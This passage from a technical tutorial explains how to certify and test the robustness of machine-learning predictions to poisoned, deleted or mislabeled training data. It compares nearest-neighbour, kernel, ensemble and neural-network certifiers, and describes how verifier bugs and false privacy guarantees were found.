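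If a tool can only certify a prediction or abstain, the predictions it doesn't certify may still be robust. In *MIBP-Cert*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2024) trained a model on a survey of adults over 50 to predict how often each person sees a doctor. Their bias model assumes that respondents may have rated their own mental health one grade too high. The tool certified 91.5% of the test predictions, and the paper concludes that for the other 8.5%, about six people in a test set of 71, such optimism "can alter the model's prediction". But the tool abstained on these cases and the paper gives no counterexample for them, so the result shows only that between 91.5% and 100% of the predictions are robust.

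An exact method resolves every case, so the range narrows to a single number, as it did for linear regression. Combining proof and testing comes close to this for nearest-neighbour classifiers.

### Nearest neighbours: certify, narrow the search, then test

A nearest-neighbour learner uses cross-validation to choose $K$, the number of neighbours that vote on a new input. It divides the training records into groups, predicts each group's labels from the other groups, and keeps the $K$ with the fewest errors. A planted record can therefore change a prediction by being one of the neighbours that vote or, even if it is far from the new input, by changing $K$.

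Li and colleagues built a three-stage tool that covers both effects. It uses the deletion rule, under which up to $n$ training records may be fake.

The first stage quickly attempts a proof. The tool checks every $K$ the learner could choose, rather than working out which one it would choose. Deleting $n$ records lets at most $n$ more distant records into the voting group, so only the $K+n$ nearest records matter. In the worst case, all $n$ deletions remove votes for the current prediction, so the tool subtracts $n$ such votes from the label counts of the $K+n$ nearest records and checks that the same label still wins. If it wins for every $K$, and every $K$ gives the same prediction on the original data, the prediction is robust.

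For example, suppose up to two records may be fake and $K$ can be 1 or 3. The four nearest records are hires and the fifth is a rejection. For $K=1$, the tool takes the three nearest records and subtracts two hires, which leaves one hire. For $K=3$, it takes the five nearest and subtracts two hires, which leaves two hires and one rejection. "Hired" is the majority label both times, so the tool certifies the prediction. This stage usually takes less than a second even on large datasets, because it only counts labels.

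If the quick proof fails, the tool narrows the search. For each $K$, it calculates how many deletions among the nearby records it would take to change the majority. Suppose there are 1,000 training records, up to two may be fake, and $K$ is always 3. The nearest five records are three hires followed by two rejections, so the prediction is "hired". Deleting one hire brings in one rejection, and the hires still win by two to one. Deleting two hires brings in both rejections, and the rejections win. Every counterexample must therefore involve deleting two of the five nearest records. There are only 10 ways to do this, compared with 500,501 datasets in the whole bias set.

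The narrowing fails if the neighbours already give another label for some possible $K$. Changing $K$ is then enough to produce a counterexample without any deletions near the input, so the tool has to keep the whole bias set. Li and colleagues call this case rare and say it never occurred in their experiments.

In the last stage, the tool retrains on the remaining datasets one at a time and stops at the first changed prediction. Choosing $K$ from scratch each time would be slow, so the tool stores the records that each $K$ misclassifies in the original data. Deleting a few records changes the neighbours of only a few others. The tool rechecks a record only if one of its neighbours was deleted and the quick proof cannot guarantee its classification.

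### Why an exhausted list is a proof

If the tool retrains on every dataset on the narrowed list and the prediction never changes, it certifies the input. The counting argument covers all the other datasets. Whatever $K$ the learner chooses for one of them, the dataset has too few deletions near the input to change the majority for that $K$.

The directed searches for neural networks had no such argument for the datasets they skipped, so running out of candidates proved nothing.

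The narrowing can't produce a false counterexample either. A dataset stays on the list because the deletions might change the prediction, but the tool reports a counterexample only if retraining confirms that they do.

### Checking the verdicts by full enumeration

Full enumeration gives the true answer on small datasets, so it can be used to check the tool's verdicts and measure how much an earlier certifier misses. Li and colleagues ran all three methods on Iris (135 training records) and Digits (1,617 images of handwritten digits). The earlier certifier also accounts for the choice of $K$, but it cannot falsify. Each cell below gives the number of inputs certified, falsified and unresolved, in that order.

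| Dataset | Records that may be fake | Inputs | Full enumeration | Earlier certifier | Combined tool | Time per input, enumeration | Time per input, combined tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 1 | 15 | 15 / 0 / 0 | 14 / 0 / 1 | 15 / 0 / 0 | 49 s | 1 s |
| Iris | 2 | 15 | 14 / 1 / 0 | 13 / 0 / 2 | 14 / 1 / 0 | 3,086 s | 5 s |
| Iris | 3 | 15 | 0 / 1 / 14 | 11 / 0 / 4 | 13 / 1 / 1 | 6,721 s | 120 s |
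| Digits | 1 | 180 | 0 / 1 / 179 | 172 / 0 / 8 | 179 / 1 / 0 | 7,168 s | 3 s |

Enumeration finished only for Iris with one or two fake records, where the combined tool reached the same verdicts. With three fake records, the bias set contains over 400,000 datasets. Checking them all at the speed of the earlier runs would take about 40 hours per flower, and the time limit was two hours.

On Digits, enumeration ran out of time for 179 of the 180 images, although one fake record gives only about 1,600 datasets to check. Each retraining must have taken more than four seconds, because the learner chose $K$ again every time. The tool's 179 certificates for Digits therefore depend on its proof and were not independently checked by enumeration.

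### What the open cases turned out to be

Li and colleagues then allowed many more fake records, up to 2% of the training set for Iris, about 1% for the medium-sized datasets and 0.3% for the two largest. The table leaves out Iris, whose results with three fake records appear above. HAR contains phone sensor readings of people's movements, Letter describes printed letters, MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR10 contains small colour photographs.

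| Dataset | Training records | Records that may be fake | Left open by the earlier certifier | Certified | Falsified | Unresolved | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,617 | 16 | 19.4% | 80.0% | 19.0% | 1.0% | 19 s |
| HAR | 9,784 | 97 | 28.3% | 71.8% | 26.8% | 0.8% | 21 s |
| Letter | 18,999 | 190 | 94.5% | 5.6% | 94.4% | 0.0% | 4 s |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 180 | 25.0% | 75.0% | 23.0% | 2.0% | 47 s |
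| CIFAR10 | 50,000 | 150 | 64.0% | 36.0% | 64.0% | 0.0% | 558 s |

The published percentages for HAR add up to 99.4%, but this hardly affects the comparison. A sound certifier can't certify a falsified input, so all the falsified inputs are among those the earlier certifier did not certify. Dividing the two columns shows that between 92% and 100% of the uncertified inputs were fragile. On these datasets, the earlier certifier had certified almost every robust prediction, and its low certification rate on Letter reflected real fragility.

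By contrast, when 1% of the COMPAS labels were in doubt, random testing of decision trees found counterexamples for only about 15 of every 97 uncertified defendants. The nearest-neighbour results can't explain why the others were uncertified, because the learning algorithm, the data and the kind of error are all different. But they show that fragile predictions alone can cause a low certification rate, just as the linear regression experiments showed that an imprecise certifier alone can.

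With fewer fake records, a larger share of the open cases were robust. On Digits with one fake record, seven of the eight predictions that the earlier certifier left open were robust. On Iris with three fake records, two of the four open predictions were robust, one was fragile and one stayed unresolved. When few predictions are fragile, more of the open cases are due to imprecision in the proof method.

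The unresolved share can fall as the number of possibly fake records rises. On MNIST, the combined tool left 10% of the inputs unresolved when one record might be fake and only 2% when 180 might be. With one possibly fake record, it found no counterexamples, so it would have had to go through its lists in full to resolve the remaining inputs, and it ran out of time. With 180, it falsified 23% of the inputs. A large unresolved share is therefore not a sign of fragile predictions.

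All the MNIST certificates at 180 fake records came from the quick proof. At this level there are so many possible deletions that even the narrowed lists are far too long to test in full, so narrowing helped only to find counterexamples. Testing the whole list is the other way to get a proof, and it works when few records are in doubt.

### Exact answers for very wide neural networks

Mohgaonkar and colleagues present ScaLabelCert, an exact method for neural networks trained on labels that may be wrong. It builds on LabelCert, an earlier exact method that can handle only a few hundred training records. ScaLabelCert works on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but only for networks whose layers are infinitely wide.

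Infinite width makes the problem easier because such a network, once trained, gives the same predictions as a kernel method. A kernel method compares the new input with every training record using a fixed measure of similarity. Let $Q_t^i$ be the similarity between the new input $t$ and record $i$, and let the label $y_i$ be 1 or −1. Mohgaonkar and colleagues use a support vector machine, a kernel method that normally gives some records more weight than others. A parameter $C$ limits each record's weight. They prove that every record gets the same weight, whatever the labels, if

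$$C \le \frac{1}{\max_i \sum_j |Q_i^j|}$$

The prediction is then the sign of $\sum_i y_i Q_t^i$. The similarities don't depend on the labels, so the ranking method for linear regression also works here. The method flips the labels that contribute most to the current prediction until the sum changes sign. If the contributions are 4, 3, 3, 2, −2 and −1, the sum is 9. Flipping the first label lowers it to 1, and flipping the second lowers it to −5. The certified radius is one, and the two flipped labels are a counterexample for a limit of two.

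With more than two classes, the method calculates how many flips each rival class needs to overtake the current winner and takes the smallest number. That number is still correct if a third class pulls ahead of both along the way, because the third class would need no more flips than the rival.

On CIFAR-10, the method certified some correct predictions against up to 1,000 wrong labels, or 2% of the training set. Mohgaonkar and colleagues measure certified accuracy, the share of inputs that are both certified and correctly classified. Certified accuracy can be much lower than the certified share, because a wrong prediction can also be robust. In the survey of older adults, certified accuracy was 50.7% when the certified share was 91.5%.

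The certificates are exact for a simple model. For CIFAR-10, a separate network first turned each image into features, and the certified classifier had one linear hidden layer. That network learned without labels, so wrong labels can't affect it, but the certificate would not cover altered images.

Real networks also have finite width. Mohgaonkar and colleagues cite a bound on the difference between the outputs of a finite network and the kernel method, which holds with high probability. The bound is a constant times $\ln w/\sqrt{w}$, where $w$ is the width of the narrowest layer. The factor $\ln w/\sqrt{w}$ is 0.09 for a width of 10,000 and 0.014 for a width of a million. If a relabelled dataset leaves the kernel method's output very close to zero, the finite network might make a different prediction.

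### Ensembles that vote

Another way to limit the effect of wrong labels is to divide the training data into separate parts, train a model on each and let the models vote. One wrong label then affects only one vote. Levine and Feizi proposed certificates for such ensembles in 2021. Their calculation uses only the models' votes, so it assumes that a single wrong label in any model's part of the data can change that model's vote.

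Suppose ten models vote eight to two and a tie goes to the current winner. Changing three votes only produces a tie, so an attacker needs to change four, and the simple certificate covers three wrong labels. But if changing any one of those votes takes at least 20 wrong labels, the attacker needs at least 80. The prediction is then robust to 79 wrong labels, so the simple certificate is correct but far too cautious.

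Mohgaonkar and colleagues' other method, EnsembleCert, first calculates how many label flips are needed to change each model's vote to each class. It then finds the combination of changed votes that alters the ensemble's prediction with the fewest flips in total. With more than two classes, calculating the exact number of flips for one model is NP-hard, so they bound it from both sides. For the lower bound, they require the new class to overtake only the current winner. For the upper bound, they flip labels one at a time until the new class beats all the others, which produces an actual relabelled dataset. The resulting bounds for the whole ensemble largely coincide in their plots, so the method leaves little unresolved.

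These tighter certificates weaken the case for dividing the data very finely. For one type of model on CIFAR-10, an ensemble of 10 withstood a median of 219 wrong labels on correctly classified inputs, compared with 173 for an ensemble of 1,000. On MNIST, the corresponding medians were 356 for 12 models and 82 for 1,200. In the largest ensembles, each model learns from only about 50 images, so a single wrong label can easily change its vote. When training penalized complex models only weakly, however, dividing the data into more parts gave better certificates.

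### Bounds for networks of ordinary width

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) follows the training of a finite-width network step by step. At each step, it keeps for each weight an interval containing every value the weight could have reached on any dataset in the bias set. If every network within the final intervals makes the same prediction, the prediction is robust.

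Suppose up to $n$ records may be fake. Each record contributes a gradient, which determines how far the record moves a weight during training. To find the largest possible average gradient for one weight, the method deletes the $n$ records with the smallest gradients. It repeats this for every weight, so it may delete different records for different weights, although deleting a record from a real dataset removes it for every weight. It also allows $n$ deletions in every batch of training data, even if the limit for the whole dataset is $n$. The intervals are therefore sound but too wide, and the extra width carries over from one step to the next. The certificates also assume the same starting weights, training settings and order of records for every dataset.

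MIBP-Cert removes much of this excess by treating each training step as an exact optimization problem. Lorenz and colleagues show the difference on a tiny network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 2. The output is

$$-\max(0,\ x_1 + x_2) + \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2)$$

The first term lies between −4 and 0 and the second between 0 and 2, so interval arithmetic gives an output between −4 and 2. But the second term is 2 only when $x_1$ is 2 and $x_2$ is 0, which makes the first term −2 and the output 0. The true maximum is 0. MIBP-Cert finds it because its optimization problem uses the same $x_1$ and $x_2$ in both terms.

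Solving the whole training run this way would take too long, so after each step the tool keeps only the lowest and highest value of each weight. This discards the relationships between the weights, so the method as a whole is not exact. It returns a certificate or abstains, but never returns a counterexample.

Lorenz and colleagues compared MIBP-Cert with two faster methods that rely mainly on intervals, one of them an early version of Sosnin and colleagues' method. The data were 100 artificial points in two classes, and every feature value could be slightly wrong. With errors of at most 0.0001, certified accuracy was between 83% and 84% for all three methods. With errors of up to 0.01, it was 81.4% for MIBP-Cert and 71.5% and 69.0% for the faster methods. MIBP-Cert's greater precision takes much more computing time. With the smallest errors, one pass through the training data took 19 seconds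 with MIBP-Cert and less than a twentieth of a second with the others.

The networks were very small, with 102 parameters in this comparison and at most 152 in the timing tests. By the same count, the network that Lorenz and colleagues trained to diagnose breast cancer from 30 features had about 660. Going from 102 to 152 parameters raised the time for one pass from about 5 to 28 seconds, so the current tool is too slow for much larger networks.

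Interval methods can handle larger problems, but their bounds may become too loose to be useful. Mohgaonkar and colleagues tested an early version of Sosnin and colleagues' method on a single layer of weights, using the same CIFAR-10 features as for their own method, ScaLabelCert. Sosnin and colleagues' method certified fewer predictions at every setting they tried. The two models were similar but not identical, so looser bounds may not account for the whole difference.

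The table summarizes how far these methods reach.

| Method | Model | Largest data mentioned above | Tightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | nearest neighbours, including the choice of $K$ | 60,000 images | 0–2% unresolved on the five larger datasets |
| Mohgaonkar and colleagues, single model | infinitely wide network on fixed features | 60,000 images | exact |
| Mohgaonkar and colleagues, ensemble | many such networks voting | 60,000 images | bounds largely coincide |
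| Lorenz and colleagues | finite networks, mostly with 20 neurons per layer | a few hundred records | exact within each training step only |
| Sosnin and colleagues, early version | finite networks and single layers | 50,000 images | sound, often loose |

These methods can therefore give exact or nearly exact answers for tens of thousands of records, but only for models with a simple structure, such as a vote among neighbours or a weighted sum of labels. For finite networks, the tightest of these methods works on models with hundreds of parameters.

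For such small networks, a tester can check the bounds by enumeration when only one label may be wrong, retraining the network once per label. If the retrained weights span most of each interval, the intervals are tight. If any weight falls outside its interval, the certifier is unsound.

### How few deletions overturn a regression result

Proofs and counterexamples can also test a conclusion drawn from a whole dataset. An economist who finds that pay rises with hours of training may ask how few workers she could remove to reverse the relationship. The sorting method for wrong labels doesn't cover deletions, but she can still find upper and lower bounds on that number.

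Let $u_i$ be the difference between worker $i$'s training hours and the average, and $v_i$ the difference between the worker's pay and the average. In a regression of pay on training alone, the slope has the same sign as $S = \sum_i u_i v_i$. If she deletes a set $R$ of $k$ workers out of $n$, the new sum is

$$S_R = S - \sum_{i \in R} u_i v_i - \frac{\left(\sum_{i \in R} u_i\right)\left(\sum_{i \in R} v_i\right)}{n-k}$$

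The last term appears because deleting workers shifts the averages.

Suppose a study has 100 workers. For 96 of them, both differences are 1 or −1. The product $u_i v_i$ is 1 for 36 of these workers and −1 for the other 60, and the differences cancel out across the group. The last four workers are extreme cases. Two have $u_i = v_i = 5$, and two have $u_i = v_i = -5$. Each has a product of 25, so $S = 36 - 60 + 100 = 76$ and the slope is positive.

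Deleting the four extreme workers lowers $S$ to −24 and reverses the slope. This is a counterexample, so the smallest number of deletions that can reverse the slope is at most four.

For a lower bound, she must show that no smaller set works. The products of any two workers add up to at most 50. Their $u_i$ add up to at most 10 in size, and so do their $v_i$, so the last term is at most $100/98 \approx 1$. Two deletions can therefore lower $S$ by at most about 51, which is not enough. For three deletions, the same calculation gives $75 + 225/97 \approx 77.3$, slightly more than 76, so the proof fails.

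The answer is therefore three or four. A computer can check all 161,700 ways to choose three workers. None reverses the slope, so the answer is four. The bound for three was loose because it allowed for three extreme workers all shifting the averages in the same direction, but only two of them are on the same side.

In a regression with more explanatory variables, each deletion also changes how the model separates their effects, so a tight lower bound is harder to compute. The upper bound is still easy to check, because the economist only needs to rerun the regression without the deleted records.

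### An order of steps and a way to report the results

A tester who wants to resolve as many inputs as possible can start with the cheapest checks and pass on only the inputs that are still open:

1. Fix the learning algorithm, the random seeds, the bias model and the list of inputs before looking at any results.
2. Run a fast certifier on every input.
3. Run random testing on the open inputs, using each retrained model for all of them.
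4. Run a directed search on the inputs that remain, and confirm each counterexample by retraining from scratch.
5. Try a slower and more precise certifier on the rest.
6. Rule out harmless datasets by proof and count those left. If the number multiplied by the retraining time is affordable, test them all.

The tester can swap steps 4 and 5, depending on whether retraining or proof takes longer. If the tester uses several limits on the number of errors, a certificate for one limit also holds for lower limits, and a counterexample also works for higher ones, so it makes sense to start certification at the highest limit and the search for counterexamples at the lowest.

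The table shows how a tester could report the results. The figures are invented, for 200 inputs that went through all the steps.

| Labels that may be wrong | Certified | Falsified | Unresolved: proof inconclusive | Unresolved: proof ran out of time or memory | Robust share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 124 | 18 | 46 | 12 | 62–91% |
| 1% | 70 | 52 | 60 | 18 | 35–74% |
| 2% | 22 | 110 | 40 | 28 | 11–45% |

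The two unresolved columns have different remedies. A faster computer may help if the proof attempt timed out, but an inconclusive attempt needs a more precise certifier or a better search. The report should also give the number of retrained models and the time limit per input, since the falsified count is hard to interpret without them.

The last column applies only to the 200 inputs. If they are a random sample from a larger population, the range for that population has to allow for sampling error at both ends. With 1% of the labels in doubt, it would widen from 35–74% to roughly 28–80%.

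## When a counterexample contradicts a certificate

When a search seems to find a counterexample for a certified input, either the search broke a rule or the certificate is false. A tester can find out which with five checks, starting with the cheapest:

1. Confirm that the altered dataset belongs to the bias set that the certificate covers.
2. Confirm that the search used the learning algorithm that the certificate covers.
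3. Retrain again and see whether the prediction still changes.
4. Check the proof against the altered dataset.
5. Check the program against the proof.

If the problem is in the search, the certificate may still be true, though it may not apply to the model in use. If the problem is in the proof or the program, every other certificate that relied on the same step is also in doubt.

### Datasets outside the bias set

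In the hiring example, the rejection of the candidate who scored 3 is robust if the company may have wrongly rejected one Black candidate. Relabelling the earlier candidate who scored 3 as a hire reverses the rejection, but this does not contradict the certificate, because the bias model allows changes only to the candidates who scored 1 and 8.

A short program can check membership from the definitions. For wrong labels, it pairs the records of the two datasets one to one, confirms that the records in each pair have identical descriptions, counts the pairs whose labels differ, and checks that each changed record meets any condition in the bias model.

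The program should compare the data as the learner received it, after any preprocessing. Many systems rescale each feature by its average before training. If a tester deletes a record and then rescales, the average shifts and every remaining record changes slightly, which the deletion rule does not allow. A decision tree would make the same predictions after such a shift, but a nearest-neighbour classifier might not. Rescaling can also count as part of the learning algorithm, but then the proof has to cover it.

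### A different learner

Antidote-P certifies a simplified version of CART, a standard algorithm for growing decision trees. Software libraries add their own rules to CART, and even a small difference from the certified version can make a counterexample appear to contradict the certificate.

A correct certificate can seem to fail if the search for counterexamples uses a different learner from the one certified, even when the two agree on the original data. Suppose one learner places its cut at the highest score in the lower group, and another places it halfway between that score and the next. On the nine hiring records they cut at 3 and at 4, and both reject the new candidate, who scored 3. Now suppose that one record may be fake, and the tester deletes the earlier candidate who scored 3, so the best cut lies somewhere between 2 and 5. The first learner cuts at 2 and hires the new candidate.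 The halfway learner cuts at 3.5 and still rejects her, as it does whichever record the tester deletes, so a certificate for that learner would still be correct.

Differences in how learners break ties are less of a problem. Meyer and colleagues say only that their learner breaks ties arbitrarily, and a library might break them by column order or at random. Antidote-P keeps tied questions and tied labels, so its certificates hold however the learner breaks ties.

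A certificate can also leave out a stage of training. Li and colleagues call Jia and others' earlier method for nearest-neighbour classifiers unsound for this reason. That method takes the number of voting neighbours, $K$, as given, so it covers planted records that change which neighbours vote but misses those that change $K$. Li and colleagues call these effects direct and indirect influence, respectively.

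For example, suppose that $K$ is 5, one record may be fake, and the six records nearest to a new candidate are two hires followed by four rejections. The vote among the five nearest is three to two for rejection. Deleting any one of them brings in the sixth, which is also a rejection, so rejections keep their majority. Her rejection is therefore robust if $K$ is fixed at 5. But deleting a record far from her might change the cross-validation errors enough to make 3 the best value of $K$. The vote among the three nearest records would then be two to one for hiring her.

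The certificate holds if the user sets $K$ to 5 by hand, but not if software chooses $K$. The user can either fix $K$ in the deployed system or use a certifier that covers the choice of $K$. A method that ignores a stage of training can still certify fewer inputs than a sound one. On CIFAR10 with up to 150 fake records, Jia and others' method certified 10% of the inputs, compared with 36% for the sound method that Li and colleagues also tested.

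### Changes that come from random training

Changing only the random seed used in training may be enough to change a neural network's close prediction, so the tester needs control models trained on the original data with other seeds. Suppose the certified model predicts "reject" for a job candidate, but 8 of 100 control models predict "hire". If 10 of 100 models trained on the altered data predict "hire", the alteration has probably made little difference.

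If 80 of the models recommend hiring her, the alteration clearly matters, but this does not refute a certificate that covers only one seed. Only a model trained on the altered data with the same starting weights, settings and order of records can contradict a certificate from Sosnin and colleagues' method.

Reusing the seed does not always reproduce those conditions. If the tester deletes one of 1,000 records and shuffles the other 999 with the same seed, many of them may end up in different batches. The tester should keep the original batches and leave a gap where the deleted record was. If the software decides when to stop training by checking the model's accuracy, altered data may also change the number of training steps. Sosnin and colleagues' assumptions rule this out. They note that their method could work under weaker assumptions, but that the bounds would be looser and take longer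 to compute.

### Certificates for randomized ensembles

Some certificates cover a training procedure that is random by design. Rose and Oprea (2026) use randomized smoothing in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*. Their procedure draws a small random sample of the training data, can add random noise to the features or labels, and trains a model with an ordinary learning algorithm, the base learner. It repeats these steps many times and combines the models' predictions by vote. They trained 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR10.

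The vote is stable because most small samples contain few altered records. Suppose someone has altered 1% of the training data and each model is trained on 20 records drawn at random. The chance that a sample contains no altered record is $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%. Even if every model trained on an altered record changes its vote, at most about 18% of the votes change. If 70% of the models originally voted to reject a candidate and 30% voted to hire her, rejection still wins by about 52% to 48%.

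Noise strengthens this argument by partly hiding small alterations. Rose and Oprea measure how far the alterations can change the distribution of the noisy samples, using a family of measures called f-divergences. One of these is the total variation distance introduced earlier. If $P(s)$ is the probability that a sample of $k$ records contains $s$ altered ones, the distance is at most

$$\tau = \sum_{s=0}^{k} P(s)\,\delta(s), \qquad \delta(s) = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{s}}{2\sigma}\right) - 1$$

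Here $\varepsilon$ is the farthest anyone can move a record's features, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Without noise, $\delta(s)$ is 1 for every sample that contains an altered record. When $\sigma = \varepsilon$, $\delta(1)$ is 0.38, and the largest possible shift in the example falls from 18% of the votes to about 7%. However, noise makes the models less accurate, so the original vote is likely to be closer.

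The certificate covers the vote rather than the base learner, so a single model trained on all the altered data may make a different prediction without contradicting it. A vote that changes after records are deleted or added does not contradict it either, because Rose and Oprea allow only replacements.

Even a changed vote may not be a counterexample. The certificate concerns the average over all possible random samples, and an ensemble of 10,000 models only estimates that average. If the true vote is evenly split, the number of votes for each label has a standard deviation of 50, so chance could easily produce a result of 5,010 to 4,990. The tester needs a majority that chance is unlikely to produce.

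The certificate itself also depends on an estimate of the original vote. Rose and Oprea set the permitted error probability at 0.001. If this applies to each input separately, up to ten of 10,000 certificates could be false on average, even if the proof and the program are correct. These false certificates could occur together, because all the inputs share the same models.

Searching for counterexamples to such a certificate takes a lot of computation because each altered dataset requires a new ensemble. Testing 10,000 datasets with 10,000 models each would take 100 million training runs.

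### Locating an error in the proof or the program

If the contradiction remains after these checks and the certificate does not allow for chance errors, the certificate is false. Antidote-P gives an interval for each quantity the learner computes, and that interval should contain the quantity's value for every dataset in the bias set. To help locate the mistake, the tester can train on the altered dataset, print every share, impurity and cost, and look for the first value outside its interval.

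The tester then calculates that interval by hand from the published formula. If the result also excludes the value, the formula is wrong. Otherwise, the program is wrong. In the hiring example, the formula gives [0.8, 1] for the share of hires in the upper group, so a program that gave [0.8, 0.9] would be wrong.

This comparison can also reveal errors when no prediction has changed, since a value can fall outside its interval without affecting the final label. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe ACT, a tool that detects unsoundness in verifiers by comparing sample runs of a network with the calculated bounds in this way.

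A contradiction involving thousands of records is hard to trace. The tester can shrink it by removing records one at a time from both the original and the altered dataset, as long as the tool still certifies the input and retraining still changes the prediction. DelBugV, a tool by Elsaleh and Katz, simplifies networks in a similar way to isolate bugs in neural-network verifiers.

### Planting counterexamples to test verifiers

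Neural-network verifiers try to prove that small changes to an input never alter a fixed network's prediction. When one verifier reports a proof and no other tool can find a counterexample, it may be unclear whether the proof is correct. In the 2023 verification competition, for example, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every case in a set where no participant had found a counterexample, but its results later turned out to be unsound.

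To test such claims, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, built networks with counterexamples that they knew about but standard searches could not find. They trained each network to misclassify chosen points by a small margin and to resist attacks everywhere else. They ran strong attacks and kept only the counterexamples that the attacks missed, which left 206 in 26 small networks. They also included 260 ordinary cases so that developers could not assume that every case had a counterexample.

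Three well-established verifiers reported proofs for cases with hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, each in one of its modes, reported proofs for all ten such cases on two networks that use average pooling, which replaces blocks of neighbouring values with their averages. The 2023 version of Marabou did so for 29 of 30 cases on three other networks.

Both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT relied on auto_LiRPA, a library for calculating bounds. It treated the distance between successive blocks as equal to their width, and gave wrong bounds without warning when the two differed. The verifiers' agreement was therefore weak evidence that either was right. The library's developers have since fixed the error. Marabou's developers suspected that the fault lay in its connection to an external solver, but the exact cause remains unknown.

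Tests with hidden counterexamples can still miss substantial errors. Zhou and colleagues deliberately narrowed the bounds in two verifiers to see when false proofs would appear. On the four networks they tried, false proofs appeared only after the bounds were narrowed by 26% to 50%, depending on the network and the verifier, so a verifier with bounds 20% too narrow would have passed the test on all four.

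Testers of training-data certificates can plant counterexamples more easily. In the earlier leaf example, any certificate for a lead of 90 is false, but a random search would almost never find a counterexample. A lead of 92 is a more sensitive test, because the 46 permitted changes produce a tie that the learner may break either way. A program that mistakenly allowed for only 45 changes would correctly refuse to certify a lead of 90 but would wrongly certify a lead of 92.

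The verification competition now includes such tests. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every case in its version of SoundnessBench had a counterexample, so any claimed proof probably indicated a bug. In 2026, a correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organizers counted as incorrect or lacking a required counterexample. Agate, an early prototype, gave 955 such answers, NeuralSAT gave 94 and α,β-CROWN gave one. The organizers count the two kinds of failure together. They usually do not know the right answer in advance, so they may miss a false proof if no tool finds a counterexample. In the long term, Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to produce proofs that others can check.

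### Rounding errors

Computers store most fractions only approximately, so a proof that is correct for exact numbers may not match what the program does. In standard double-precision arithmetic, $0.8 \times (1 - 0.8)$ comes out slightly below 0.16 and $0.2 \times (1 - 0.2)$ slightly above it. If two questions in a decision tree have equal scores in exact arithmetic, rounding may determine which one the learner chooses.

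Rounding can also make a certifier unsound. If it makes the least upper bound slightly too low, the certifier may discard a question that the learner could choose. To prevent this, the certifier can round the lower end of every interval down and the upper end up, or calculate with exact fractions.

Earlier verification competitions allowed a counterexample to break the input limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove that no counterexample existed within the limits while another received credit for one just outside them. Since 2026, the altered input must satisfy the limits exactly. The organizers run the network on that input in a fixed software environment. If the output misses the condition for a counterexample by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result does not count as evidence against another tool's proof.

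A tester can apply the same rule to training data. If a scale may be off by up to 5 grams, a dataset that changes a weight by 5.0001 grams is outside the bias set. If a counterexample moves a linear model's output barely past the cutoff, the tester should recalculate the output with higher precision before calling the certificate false. For wrong labels, the tester checks membership in the bias set by counting the changed labels, so rounding cannot affect the result.

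### A privacy guarantee that an audit refuted

A well-documented refutation of a proved guarantee about training data comes from differential privacy, a property of randomized training procedures that limits how much adding one record can change the probability of any result. The parameter $\varepsilon$ sets the limit, with smaller values giving more privacy, and $\delta$ allows a small exception.

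An auditor tries to tell from a trained model whether its training data included a particular record. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of models trained with the record that the auditor identifies correctly. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of models trained without it that the auditor wrongly identifies as having used it. Differential privacy requires

$$\frac{\text{TPR} - \delta}{\text{FPR}} \le e^{\varepsilon}$$

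The proof gives an upper bound on $\varepsilon$, and the audit gives a lower bound. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, the guarantee is false. Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea used audits in 2020 to study how tight the proved bounds were. Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues showed in *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022) that audits could also find bugs.

Tramèr and colleagues tested a published program that trained a network to recognize handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy. Its developers claimed an $\varepsilon$ of 0.21 and a $\delta$ of 0.00001. Tramèr and colleagues mislabeled a test image and drew a checkerboard in one corner. They trained 100,000 models on the original 60,000 images and another 100,000 on the same images plus the altered one. If a model's error on the altered image was below a threshold, they guessed that the model had trained on that image.

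They made this guess for 174 of the models trained without the image and 4,922 of those trained with it. If the claimed level of privacy had held, 174 false positives would have meant at most about 216 true positives. After allowing strictly for chance, the audit showed that $\varepsilon$ was at least 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value.

Tramèr and colleagues chose the image and the threshold with separate sets of models, which they then discarded. Otherwise they might have picked an image that looked revealing only by chance. They note that training 1,000 models, which takes about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence.

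The fault was in the program. To protect privacy, it limited each record's effect on training and added random noise in proportion to that limit. It had already divided these effects by the batch size of 4,096, but it divided by the batch size again when calculating the noise, which made the noise 4,096 times too small. The developers accepted the finding and began to correct the noise, although the correction makes the model considerably less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two similar mistakes in other privacy software.

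Finding no violation in the audit would not have confirmed the guarantee, just as finding no counterexample does not confirm a certificate. The guarantee covers every possible extra record, and a different record might have revealed a violation. Unlike a search for counterexamples, the audit needed many models, because differential privacy is a claim about probabilities.

Later work tries to reduce the computation audits need and make them more informative. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) studies audits that train only one model and then guess which of a set of known records it learned from. For some algorithms, these audits seem to underestimate $\varepsilon$ even with plenty of data, so they could miss a false guarantee. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) argues that audits based only on inputs and outputs work poorly on modern programs that chain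 many components together, and proposes "gray-box" auditing as a debugging tool for developers.

### Where to look for false certificates

A search for false certificates should use only certified inputs, unlike the random testing on COMPAS, and make as many changes to the training data as each certificate allows. If a prediction is certified for 46 wrong labels but not for 47, the tester should concentrate on datasets with the 46 label changes most likely to change the prediction.

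Predictions certified by a small margin deserve the most attention. For a decision tree, the margin is the gap between the lowest possible share of the winning label and the highest possible share of any other label. When this gap is small, an interval that is slightly too narrow is more likely to produce a false certificate.

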